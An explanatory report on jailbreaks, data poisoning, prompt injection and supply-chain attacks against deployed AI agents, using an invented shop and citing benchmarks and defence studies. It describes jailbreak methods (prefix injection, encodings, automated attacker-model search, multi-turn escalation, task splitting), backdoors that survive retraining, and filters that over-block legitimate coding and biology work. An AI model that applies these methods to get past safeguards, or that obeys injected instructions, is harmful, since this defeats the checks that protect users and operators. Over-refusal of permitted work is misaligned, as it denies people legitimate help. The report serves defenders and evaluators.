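# Jailbreak, data-poisoning and supply-chain risks in deployed AI systems, and how standards bodies, regulators and insurers assess them

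## How AI systems are built and where attackers can reach them

Companies use AI systems to answer customers, write software and process documents. Attackers can make these systems misbehave in several ways. A user can phrase requests to get past the safeguards (refusal training, filters, monitoring) meant to stop the system from doing harm. An outsider can corrupt the data from which the system learned. Someone can also tamper with the AI supply chain, meaning the outside data, models, software, tools and services on which the system depends. Much of this requires no conventional break-in, because the attacker uses channels that the system must keep open to work.

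The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, writes technical standards and voluntary guidance. Its *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out a taxonomy of attacks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the *International AI Safety Report* for governments, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it carries.

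Larkfield, an invented online shop for household goods, wants an AI agent for customer service that can answer questions, cancel orders and arrange returns. An agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running code or sending email, over several steps. Larkfield's design follows environments that researchers have built for testing. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has a mock retailer with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) adds a mock bank whose agent has to search about 700 internal documents. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so Larkfield buys one in instead of training its own.

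### From raw text to a finished model

The supplier first collects text from across the internet, removes duplicates and some harmful material, and puts the rest into a uniform format. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters might need 11 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of training text. No team could read that much, and usually no single organisation controls all the sources. Some published datasets are only lists of web addresses, so what a developer gets depends on who owns those sites at the time of download.

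In the next stage, pretraining, the developer trains a neural network, a large set of connected simple calculating units, to predict the next token in the text. After a wrong prediction, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections between units. These strengths are called weights, and a finished model is essentially a very large file of them. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

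The result, a "base model", can continue almost any text, including text that no shop would want to send to a customer. The developer therefore fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material. Some of this material is good sample answers. In another common method, people rate the model's outputs, and the algorithm shifts the weights towards the kind they rate highly. Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. It makes certain outputs less likely but does not reliably remove the abilities behind them, so Vassilev and colleagues treat recovering those abilities as one of the attackers' goals.

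### From the model to the shop's agent

Larkfield can use a model that stays on the supplier's servers, with Larkfield's software sending and receiving text over the internet. Or it can use an open-weight model, whose weights the supplier publishes so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Customers would hardly notice the difference, but the choice matters a good deal for security because it determines who can alter the model and who can repair it.

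Larkfield then writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that its software places ahead of every conversation. *τ²-Bench* (2025), which extends the mock-retailer design, uses a short system prompt that identifies the model as a customer service agent, requires it to follow the company's policy, and then includes that policy in full.

A policy cannot cover everything a customer might ask, so Larkfield adds retrieval. When a customer asks how to descale a kettle, a search program finds the relevant pages in the shop's files and puts them into the model's input. Larkfield can then change the information the agent uses by editing a document, without retraining the model.

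The agent acts through tools, which are ordinary pieces of software, such as a function that cancels an order. The model calls a tool by writing out its name and the details it needs. The agent's software then runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text, which may lead to another call. The mock retailer of Yao and colleagues has 15 such tools, seven of which change the database.

Anyone who can sway the model can get round a rule that exists only as a sentence in its policy, but not one that is checked in code. The same test environments have both kinds. If the model tries to charge a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error whatever the model has written. But the rules on paid bags exist only in the airline's written policy, so the agent has to work out for itself how many bags the passenger must pay for and enter the number.

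A safety test of the model alone therefore covers only part of Larkfield's exposure. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on company records, tests the whole system because the same base model can behave differently when its tools or routing change.

The model receives Larkfield's instructions, the customer's question, the retrieved pages and the tool results as one long text. Nothing in the format reliably separates instructions from material the model should only read. Vassilev and colleagues see this as the root of many weaknesses in such applications, and compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs what a website visitor typed as if it were a command.

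### Four kinds of access

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on generative AI partly by what the attacker can control, and list four capabilities. Each applies somewhere on Larkfield's path.

**Control of training data** is the ability to insert or alter some of the examples from which a model learns. Using it to make the model behave as the attacker wants is called data poisoning. The most obvious target is the web text that the supplier collects, but the human ratings used in fine-tuning are also exposed, since many different people produce them. If Larkfield fine-tunes the model on past customer chats, anyone who writes to the shop also contributes training data. The attacker may want wrong answers to a few particular questions, or a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A backdoor is of little use until the trigger reaches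 the finished model, so the attacker generally also needs a way to send the model input, such as a public chat window.

**Query access** is the ability to send inputs to the model, which every Larkfield customer has. It allows jailbreaks, in which the system's own user writes an input designed to get past restrictions on what the model may produce. A universal jailbreak is one method that works across many different forbidden requests, so it is much more useful to an attacker than a trick that works once. A customer can also override Larkfield's instructions without asking for any dangerous text, for example by persuading the agent to grant a refund that the policy rules out. This is usually called direct prompt injection. Other attackers try to extract the system prompt or learn about the model's internal design from its answers.

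**Control of resources** means control over something the model will read while it is running, such as a document or a web page. It allows indirect prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in that content. At Larkfield, the instructions could be hidden in a product review, an emailed complaint or a manufacturer's manual in the retrieval files. The user may be innocent and may also be the victim, for example if the hidden text leads the agent to send their order history elsewhere.

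**Control of the model** is the ability to change its weights. Anyone can change the weights of an open-weight model, and some suppliers of closed models sell a limited form of this control as a fine-tuning service. A person might use it to remove a model's refusals and keep the result for themselves. They might also tamper with a model and pass it on to others who build on it, which is called model poisoning. Larkfield would be exposed to this if it tried to save money by downloading a "retail-ready" version of a well-known model that a stranger had posted on a hosting site.

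The four capabilities do not cover the whole supply chain. If the connector between Larkfield's agent and its parcel carrier contained conventional malicious code, Larkfield would miss it by checking only for those four. Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks mostly to existing cybersecurity taxonomies, although their separate list for predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast rather than generate) does include control of source code.

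### Measuring how often attacks work

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. NIST's glossary has no entry for it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this definition leaves out. Researchers generally start with a list of forbidden requests and report the fraction for which they obtained an answer. The rate is therefore the share of requests answered, not the share of attempts that succeeded, and it depends heavily on how many times the researchers tried each request.

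If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. If *p* is 1%, that chance is about 10% after ten tries and 98% after 392.

Repeating a request many times is a strong attack, even without a jailbreak. One published study compared two jailbreak methods on the same model and concluded that the one scoring 89% was more effective than the one scoring 31%. But the higher-scoring method had drawn 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one for judgement, while the other had drawn only one. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own test on Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open-weight model. They sent 160 supposedly harmful requests 50 times each, with no jailbreak and with the randomness of the output set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged a success. The best purpose-built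 jailbreak in an earlier study had reached 88%, but with a different judge, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

The judge is often another AI model, which adds another source of error. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both actually fail half the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's replies correctly. The judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so one appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%.

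Larkfield should ask how many attempts any figure in a supplier's brochure is based on, because a customer might try ten times but a script can keep trying all night. The better figures state the limit. For example, the developers' prompt injection results that Bengio and colleagues chart count success within ten attempts.

### Why the risks outlast the repairs

Larkfield's supplier will fix flaws as they come to light. The risks persist all the same, in three different senses.

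A fix for one jailbreak may work well, but people keep finding new ones. Developers train models to handle attacks that they construct themselves or collect from others, but they need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it. Bengio and colleagues call this a game of "cat and mouse". They note that many leading models now resist most of the familiar jailbreaks, but that one crowd-sourced project gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on state-of-the-art models.

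Further training can fail to remove a backdoor planted by poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors in a pretrained model survived fine-tuning by its later users, and others in which they survived additional safety training. A likely reason is that training corrects a model's behaviour on the inputs in the training data, and a sensible attacker picks a trigger that ordinary inputs do not contain. Larkfield could fine-tune on thousands of its own conversations, see only good behaviour, and still have the backdoor.

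A fix for a released model may never reach everyone who uses it. If Larkfield rents access to a model on the supplier's servers, the supplier can fix it once for every client. If Larkfield has downloaded the weights, the supplier can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Hosting sites can take the flawed file down, which stops casual users, but Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can recall the copies already on other people's machines, and that developers who build on such a model inherit its flaws. A firm may be running a model derived from the flawed one under a different name, having bought it from an intermediary. Unless the firm has provenance for its model, a verifiable record of where it came from and who changed it, the firm may miss a public warning about the original.

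## How jailbreaks get past a model's refusals

A refusal is a learned tendency, not a rule checked in code, because refusal training only makes certain outputs less likely. A model declines a request when a refusal is the most likely continuation of its input, so a user who changes the input can make another continuation more likely.

### Refusal as a learned habit

Experiments on open-weight models suggest that the habit of refusing is fairly shallow. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with versions that had no such training, and found that most of the difference lay in the first few tokens of the reply. Even a model without safety training tends to look safe once its reply begins with "I cannot", because people rarely refuse something in writing and then supply it. So training can produce safe-looking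 replies just by making such openings more likely, and may leave the model's behaviour after the opening almost unchanged.

A neural network represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a "direction" is a pattern in those numbers that goes with some behaviour. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identified one such direction for refusal in each of 13 open chat models. Erasing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, with little effect on its other abilities, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests.

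*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews evidence that many directions in a model's activations can produce refusal, and that the pattern marking a request as harmful is separate from the one that triggers refusal. A jailbreak may therefore suppress the refusal even when the model still represents the request as harmful. If so, an attacker does not always need to disguise the request.

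Refusal also depends more on some weights than on others. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) reports experiments that copied blocks of weights from two safety-trained models into their counterparts without safety training. Copying the layers that process each token separately transferred at least 2.7 times as much refusal as copying the layers that pass information between tokens. This concentration helps explain why later fine-tuning can damage refusals so easily. All of this evidence comes from open-weight models, though, and refusals in the newest closed models may be less shallow.

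### Competing objectives

NIST sorts hand-written jailbreaks by two causes proposed in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). One is a conflict among the developer's aims. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, but an attacker can write a request that the model can refuse only by continuing the text implausibly and disobeying instructions.

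In a prefix injection, the user asks for something forbidden and also tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase. The model follows the instruction about the phrase because it is harmless, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions. A refusal would be very unusual after such an opening. The attack controls the opening tokens, where safety training has most of its effect. Wei and colleagues tested whether the phrase mattered by replacing it with "Hello!", and GPT-4 no longer gave the harmful answers.

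Refusal suppression exploits the same conflict by forbidding the words that refusals usually contain. When Wei and colleagues reversed those rules to encourage apologies, the attack produced no forbidden content on any request. Style injection requires a writing style that doesn't suit the model's rather formal refusals, and role-play asks the model to speak as a character without restrictions. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) groups claims of an educational or research purpose with these attacks because they give the model more reason to be helpful.

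Wei and colleagues doubt that larger models will solve this, because the conflict lies in what developers train for.

### Mismatched generalisation

The other cause is that pretraining uses a huge variety of text, while refusal training uses a much smaller set of examples. A model therefore ends up with abilities that its safety training never covered, and it can fully understand requests that fall outside that training.

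The clearest case in *Jailbroken* is Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 had apparently learned to read it during pretraining. Its safety training probably contained few or no harmful requests in Base64, and the model followed encoded requests that it would have refused in plain English. NIST lists similar tricks for characters (ciphers and Morse code), sensitive words (synonyms or chopped-up spellings) and whole prompts (translation into a less common language). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a request in Swahili as its example.

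A larger model can be easier to jailbreak with coded or translated requests because it understands more codes and languages. Wei and colleagues conclude that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model itself. This is a problem for small filters placed in front of large models, since the model may understand messages that the filter cannot.

Attackers can also combine tricks, and training a model against each one separately does not necessarily protect it against the combination. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for such attacks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. They did this for FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards. Some blocks carry the request, while others add a persona, forge an earlier conversation or re-encode the text. An attacker can combine them in more than 100 million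 valid ways.

### Optimised inputs and their transfer

A program can write the jailbreak too. The attacker gives it a forbidden request, some filler text and a number to increase, usually the probability that the reply will begin with a word such as "Sure". On an open-weight model, the program can estimate how each change to the filler would affect that probability, using the same mathematics that adjusts the weights in training. It makes the most promising changes and repeats the process. Some versions optimise a single piece of filler across many requests at once, producing a universal jailbreak.

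The filler often looks like gibberish, but Arditi and colleagues found that such strings suppress the refusal direction as the model processes the text. Gibberish is fairly easy for a filter to spot, so some attackers also try to make the filler resemble natural language.

The calculation needs the weights, which a closed model's supplier keeps private. But some strings found on open-weight models also work on closed ones, probably because developers train their models on similar text in similar ways. NIST therefore considers open-weight models a feasible route for attacking closed systems. An attacker can also search without the weights by trying random changes and keeping those that help, but many such methods need the model's word probabilities, which a supplier can withhold. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) proposes an automated way to search for jailbreaks when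 a system's only feedback is whether it has flagged a query.

### Search by an attacker model

A more flexible kind of automated attack uses three models: an attacker, a target and a judge. In PAIR, the attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies, and the judge scores the reply for harmfulness. If the target refuses, the attacker model rewrites the prompt to get around the refusal. TAP, a related method, searches a tree of prompts by trying several rewrites at each step, dropping the weak ones and developing the rest.

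An attacker model can write and revise the prompts without human help, and the person running the attack only needs to be able to send text to the target and read its answers. The method works because a refusal often indicates what the target objected to, and the next prompt can leave that out. People running these attacks generally choose an open-weight attacker model with its refusals already removed, since an ordinary one might decline to help.

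### Long conversations

Some attacks work over many messages. NIST's example is Crescendo, in which the user begins with innocent questions and moves towards the forbidden subject in small steps, building on the model's replies. Its inventors first wrote the messages by hand and then had another model write them.

The model's earlier answers are part of the text that it continues, so past cooperation makes further cooperation more likely and past refusals make it less likely. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, calculate that a user who fails to sway a model at the start needs more text in total than a single long prompt would have required, because the model's well-behaved replies make it harder to sway. That may be why the Crescendo attack opens with questions that the model will readily answer. Where the software lets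 a user supply the earlier conversation, an attacker can save time by forging one in which the model has already complied.

### Splitting a harmful task

An attacker can also break a harmful task into parts that look harmless. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues call these mosaic prompts in *LLM Censorship* (2023) and give ransomware as an example. Ransomware consists largely of ordinary functions, such as file encryption, which many honest programmers also need. The attacker can request each function in a separate conversation and assemble the program offline.

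*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes an attack in which a weaker model splits a harmful task into innocent-looking questions, a stronger, well-guarded model answers them, and the weaker model combines the answers. The attacker never has to trick the stronger model, because each question is one it ought to answer. In tests on cybersecurity questions, this gave attackers a modest advantage over asking directly, and the advantage was larger on biology questions.

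Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the attacker knows how the pieces fit together. A model will print every letter of the alphabet, but nobody can use those letters to spell out a secret formula without already knowing it. The method probably most helps people who can plan a task but lack some of the expertise to carry it out.

Checking each request by itself cannot stop this, so a monitor has to look at a user's requests together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines attackers who spread their requests over several accounts. The service can look for links in timing, wording or network routes, but these signals are imperfect, so it may link too few requests and miss the attack, or link too many and block innocent customers. Larkfield would be in an even weaker position because it would see only its own chats, and an attacker could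 put the next question to another company's assistant.

### Two theoretical limits

NIST cites two proofs that jailbreaks will always be possible in some form, but both depend on important assumptions.

Wolf and colleagues treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. The bad source has a weight *α*, which safety training makes very small. Every sentence of a prompt then counts as evidence about which source is producing the text. If the attacker writes sentences typical of the bad source, each one multiplies the odds in its favour by roughly e^*β*, where *β* measures how easy it is to tell the two sources apart. After *n* sentences the odds are about *α* × e^(*βn*), and they reach even when *n* = ln(1/*α*)/*β*. For the model to come within *ε* of the bad source's behaviour score, the theorem guarantees that a prompt of this length is enough:

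(1/*β*) × (ln(1/*α*) + ln(1/*ε*) + ln 4) sentences.

So any behaviour with a weight above zero has some prompt that brings it out. The prompt length that guarantees this grows only logarithmically as the bad source gets rarer. If a developer makes that source a thousand times rarer, the guaranteed prompt grows by 6.9/*β* sentences, which is between a third of a sentence and one and a half sentences for the values of *β* that Wolf and colleagues estimated on Llama models.

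The proof assumes that a real model divides into two such sources, that they remain distinguishable however long the text becomes, and that the bad one stays bad whatever the prompt. Nobody can extract these sources from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues experimented with a copy fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for the bad source. They tested traits such as agreeableness, which are quite different from a willingness to help with a weapon. The theorem also covers only the model itself, without any filter around it.

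Glukhov and colleagues consider a filter that reads a model's output and blocks anything with a forbidden meaning, even if it is in code. They assume that the model can write its answer in any reversible code the user asks for, and that the user may know how to decode it. Any innocent-looking output could then be a forbidden text in some code, and the filter can't determine whether the user is able to decode it. A safe filter must therefore block every output, unless no text is forbidden, in which case it permits every output.

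That is a severe standard, because it includes codes that an attacker could devise only by already knowing the answer. Real models also make mistakes when they encode text, though access to a tool for running code helps. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result does not apply to a monitor that also reads the user's input, and they do not consider monitors that inspect the model's internal calculations. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to prompt filters. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, it proves that for some models no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones, but the proof does not settle whether the models now in use are among them.

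The proofs do not establish how much work an attack takes. Wolf and colleagues bound the length of the prompt but not the work of finding it, and their method draws sentences from the bad source, which an outsider attacking a closed model could only imitate. Neither proof guarantees a useful answer, since a model cannot explain how to make something if it lacks the information, even when it no longer refuses.

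In practice, the cost of finding a jailbreak varies widely between models. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of their building blocks on each of four leading models. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If the assumptions of Wolf and colleagues hold, their theorem applies to all four models. NIST still recommends testing, which can raise the effort required beyond what most would-be attackers will put in.

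The number of attempts a jailbreak needs also varies from one request to the next. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) repeated randomised attacks up to 100 times and found that some requests succeeded on nearly every try, while a large share never succeeded. A formula that gives every request the same chance of success per try would therefore overestimate how well repeated attempts work on the hardest requests.

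### Which attacks still work in 2026

The best-known jailbreaks of 2023 and 2024 now mostly fail against the strongest closed models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five AI judges confirmed it.

| Attack | Attempts allowed | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
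|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tricks (encodings, ciphers, split words, role-play and others) | One try for each of six tricks | 0.17% of tries | 0.04% of tries | Not run |
| Persuasion (appeals to authority, hypotheticals) | One rewording per request | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| PAIR | Up to 12 rewrites in each of 8 parallel runs | 7.7% | 4.7% (partial run) | Not run |
| TAP | A search tree three levels deep | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

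Adaptive search clearly outperforms the fixed tricks, usually succeeding within one or two rewrites. Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor, mainly on persuasion, but Franco used a different attacker model for that later round, so the results are not entirely comparable.

Older jailbreaks still work against weaker models. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tried eleven known single-message attacks on eight open-weight models for the industry group MLCommons, in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. The attacks raised the share of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65%. Role-play, templates and attacks that put the request inside another format were especially effective. The increase was about 21 percentage points for the three smallest models, but three of the larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Timm and colleagues expect developers to block the exact wording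 of widely shared prompts, so they rewrote the prompts but kept the underlying mechanism.

Rankings of the jailbreak families deserve some caution because measured success rates can depend heavily on how responses are judged. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports tests on older models in which persuasion attacks succeeded in 52.7% of 150 cases under one judging method and 6.7% under another. In Franco's results, the wide gap between fixed tricks and adaptive search is therefore more trustworthy than the order of two methods a few points apart.

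Attacks increasingly target what a model does before or between its replies. *SoK* (Mia, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research up to August 2026, classifies 116 jailbreaks. One recent method has the model work through a long stretch of harmless reasoning, which weakens its refusal of the harmful request. Other methods use training to plan an entire conversation, or split a harmful request over several turns and have the model reassemble it. Against agents, attackers have chained tool calls into a harmful sequence and planted text in the agent's stored memory that takes effect in a later session. Attackers who are not an agent's users can also reach it through the content it reads.

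Mia and colleagues tested two small open-weight models and found that a filter could make the final reply safe while the planning, memory or tool use behind it remained unsafe. If Larkfield checked only its agent's outgoing messages, it would approve a polite reply from an agent that had already issued a refund that broke the shop's policy.

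## How well defences against jailbreaks hold up

Developers seldom rely on refusal training alone. They also filter the model's inputs and outputs, watch customers' accounts for signs of misuse and sometimes leave dangerous material out of the training data. No layer stops every attack, so the useful comparison is how much work each one adds for attackers and how much trouble it causes everyone else.

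### Training against known attacks

In adversarial training, developers fine-tune a model on known or invented jailbreaks, hoping that enough varied examples will also help it resist attacks that were not in its training data. Because the defence is built into the model's weights, it adds no computation when the model answers a request. However, a model trained on many attacks disguised as fiction or research may start refusing legitimate requests from novelists and researchers.

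Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported near-zero success rates for attackers. With no limit on computing power, the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. None proved robust, including the three that relied on training against adversarial examples.

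The original tests had been too easy. Researchers usually check a defence by replaying a fixed set of old jailbreaks, or by running a generic attack program with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues tailored the attack to each defence. They trained an attacker model by rewarding it for prompts that came closer to working, ran automated searches for successful prompts, and held an online contest with more than 500 people.

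One of the 12 defences repeats the user's request after any outside text, so that the model keeps track of its task. Ready-made attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack presented the malicious task as a step the model had to finish before it could do what the user wanted, which repeating the request does not counter. Another defence adds a warning to the prompt, with wording that a program has optimised against known jailbreaks. Attacks succeeded against it 98% of the time.

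Nasr and colleagues' results are limited because they tested each defence by itself, while companies combine several. They also set out to learn whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take.

### Filters around the model

A classifier here is a smaller model that reads a conversation and blocks it if it looks dangerous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed tests of these classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to permit (such as explaining the properties of household chemicals) and what to forbid (such as acquiring restricted ones). A model then wrote example conversations for each category, and the researchers translated them, reworded them and put them in the form of known jailbreaks. They trained one classifier on users' inputs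 and another on the model's outputs. The output classifier checks the answer token by token, so it can stop a reply before it is finished.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying hackers to report flaws. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. Nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report looked like a success, but a software fault had helped by letting through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the answer.

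The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use, so Anthropic trained an improved version. In automated tests, the improved version refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts not used in its training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed by 23.7%. These modest increases are for the improved version, but the thousands of hours of human testing were done on the stricter prototype.

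Further testing exposed weaknesses to two kinds of attack. In the first, the user splits a request into fragments, scatters them through harmless text, such as a long piece of computer code, and asks the model to reassemble them. In the second, the user has the model answer in metaphors or with substitute names, so that the output classifier does not flag the answer. Testers from the British and US governments also found universal jailbreaks of this sort, and Anthropic used their findings to improve the filters.

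Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with an "exchange classifier", which judges each answer together with the question that prompted it. An answer disguised as a riddle is easier to recognise when the classifier can also read the prompt. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers, so the team added a lightweight first stage that screens all traffic and passes on about a tenth of it. The first stage can be oversuspicious because it only refers conversations for further checking. The final version also uses linear probes, which are simple calculations on the numbers that the main model has already produced while writing its answer, and which need almost no extra compute.

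Anthropic paid people to try to make each version answer eight forbidden questions. In the table, a serious flaw is an attack that got answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The last column shows running cost relative to the older pair, which is set to 1.

| Filter | Attack effort | Serious flaws found | Attacks that answered all eight questions | Running cost |
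|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 queries | 13 | Four, after 27 hours on average | 1 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 queries | 2 | One, after 100 hours | 1.5 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 queries | 5 | None at an unguarded model's level of detail | About 0.3 |
| Two stages with probes | More than 1,700 hours | Fewest per query | None at an unguarded model's level of detail | About 0.04 |

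The final version flagged only 0.05% of real traffic, or one exchange in 2,000, and is much cheaper and more convenient than earlier versions. The improvement in security is harder to measure. The numbers of flaws found, two and five, are small, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds. The first two rows also count answers with half the detail of an unguarded model's, while the last two seem to apply a stricter test. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, a month after their paper, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced that its automated search method, boundary point jailbreaking, produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

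A jailbreak that gets through may still make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions, first plainly and then in the disguises used by two of the attacks. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one disguise and to 32.3% with the other. Someone who can't check the chemistry would have trouble using such answers. However, the difference between the two disguises suggests that a patient attacker could find one that reduces accuracy less.

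### When harmless requests look like harmful ones

Filters for hacking block far more legitimate work than filters for chemical weapons, as Anthropic's releases in 2026 showed. Many people have innocent reasons to look for security flaws in software, and their requests read much the same as an attacker's, whereas almost nobody has an innocent reason to ask how to scale up production of a nerve agent.

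Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June with biology and cybersecurity filters that pass blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company tuned the filters conservatively, and its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that just under 5% of sessions trigger them. A session can contain many exchanges, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05% for the weapons filter, but the biology and cybersecurity filters are clearly more burdensome. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad, but accepted that the company had reason to err in that direction.

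Within days, Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak in which Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them. The US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not check customers' nationality in real time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that much weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model tested could write the same exploit. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

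Anthropic responded by adding another classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. However, it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). If Larkfield's programmers used Fable 5 to fix the shop's checkout page, some of their harmless questions would have gone to the older model.

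Later releases loosened the filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, describes fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch and a policy of letting all users search source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic had found no jailbreak of critical severity. Franco's persuasion attacks on the same model sometimes worked, but this does not contradict Anthropic's finding, because Franco counted harmful answers of every kind.

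Fable 5.2 followed in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), early testing showed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, many of the earlier blocks came from imprecise filters and added no security.

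Layering defences helps less than multiplying their miss rates suggests. If two filters each missed one attack in ten, independently of each other, only one attack in a hundred would pass both. But attackers choose their prompts, so the filters' mistakes may not be independent. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), a summary of an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, describes tests in which layered protections collapsed once attackers wrote prompts that targeted each filter in turn. An attacker who can tell which layer stopped a prompt can work on that layer alone. Fable 5 notifies users when a filter has blocked their request, which is fair to honest customers but also gives automated attacks the feedback they need.

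### Watching accounts

Filters act during a conversation, but a developer can also review traffic afterwards and ban customers who seem to be attacking the system. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into ones to allow, monitor or block (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). Monitoring lets the company answer a doubtful request and watch what the customer asks next.

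Such monitoring need not slow down the reply, but it reduces customers' privacy. Anyone who uses Fable 5 has to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. A false alarm is also more serious here than in a filter, because the customer can lose an account rather than a single answer.

There is little public evidence on how well account bans work. The best argument for them is that attackers must send many queries to get past the filters. Anthropic's paid attackers sent more than 50,000 queries for every serious flaw they found in the older classifiers, and more than 110,000 for each one in the exchange classifier. A stranger sending that many questions about nerve agents would probably be banned long before finding a flaw.

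Bans work less well against attackers who spread their queries over many accounts or develop their jailbreaks on another model. An attacker can refine a method on an open-weight model without being monitored, then use it on the guarded model with little further work. A jailbreak that gets past the filter is also logged as harmless, so a reviewer who relies on the same classifier will miss it too.

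### Leaving the knowledge out

Refusals, filters and bans restrict access to dangerous knowledge that a model already contains. A developer can instead try to keep that knowledge out of the model during training. This matters most for open-weight models, whose users can remove the other safeguards.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested data filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers removed text on dual-use biology (knowledge that serves both medicine and weapons), about 8–9% of the training data according to the University of Oxford, and trained the models from scratch on the rest. The models' general abilities did not suffer. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing biology, as an attacker might, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens. UK AISI, which took part, estimates that filtering can be more than ten times as effective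 against such attacks as defences added after training.

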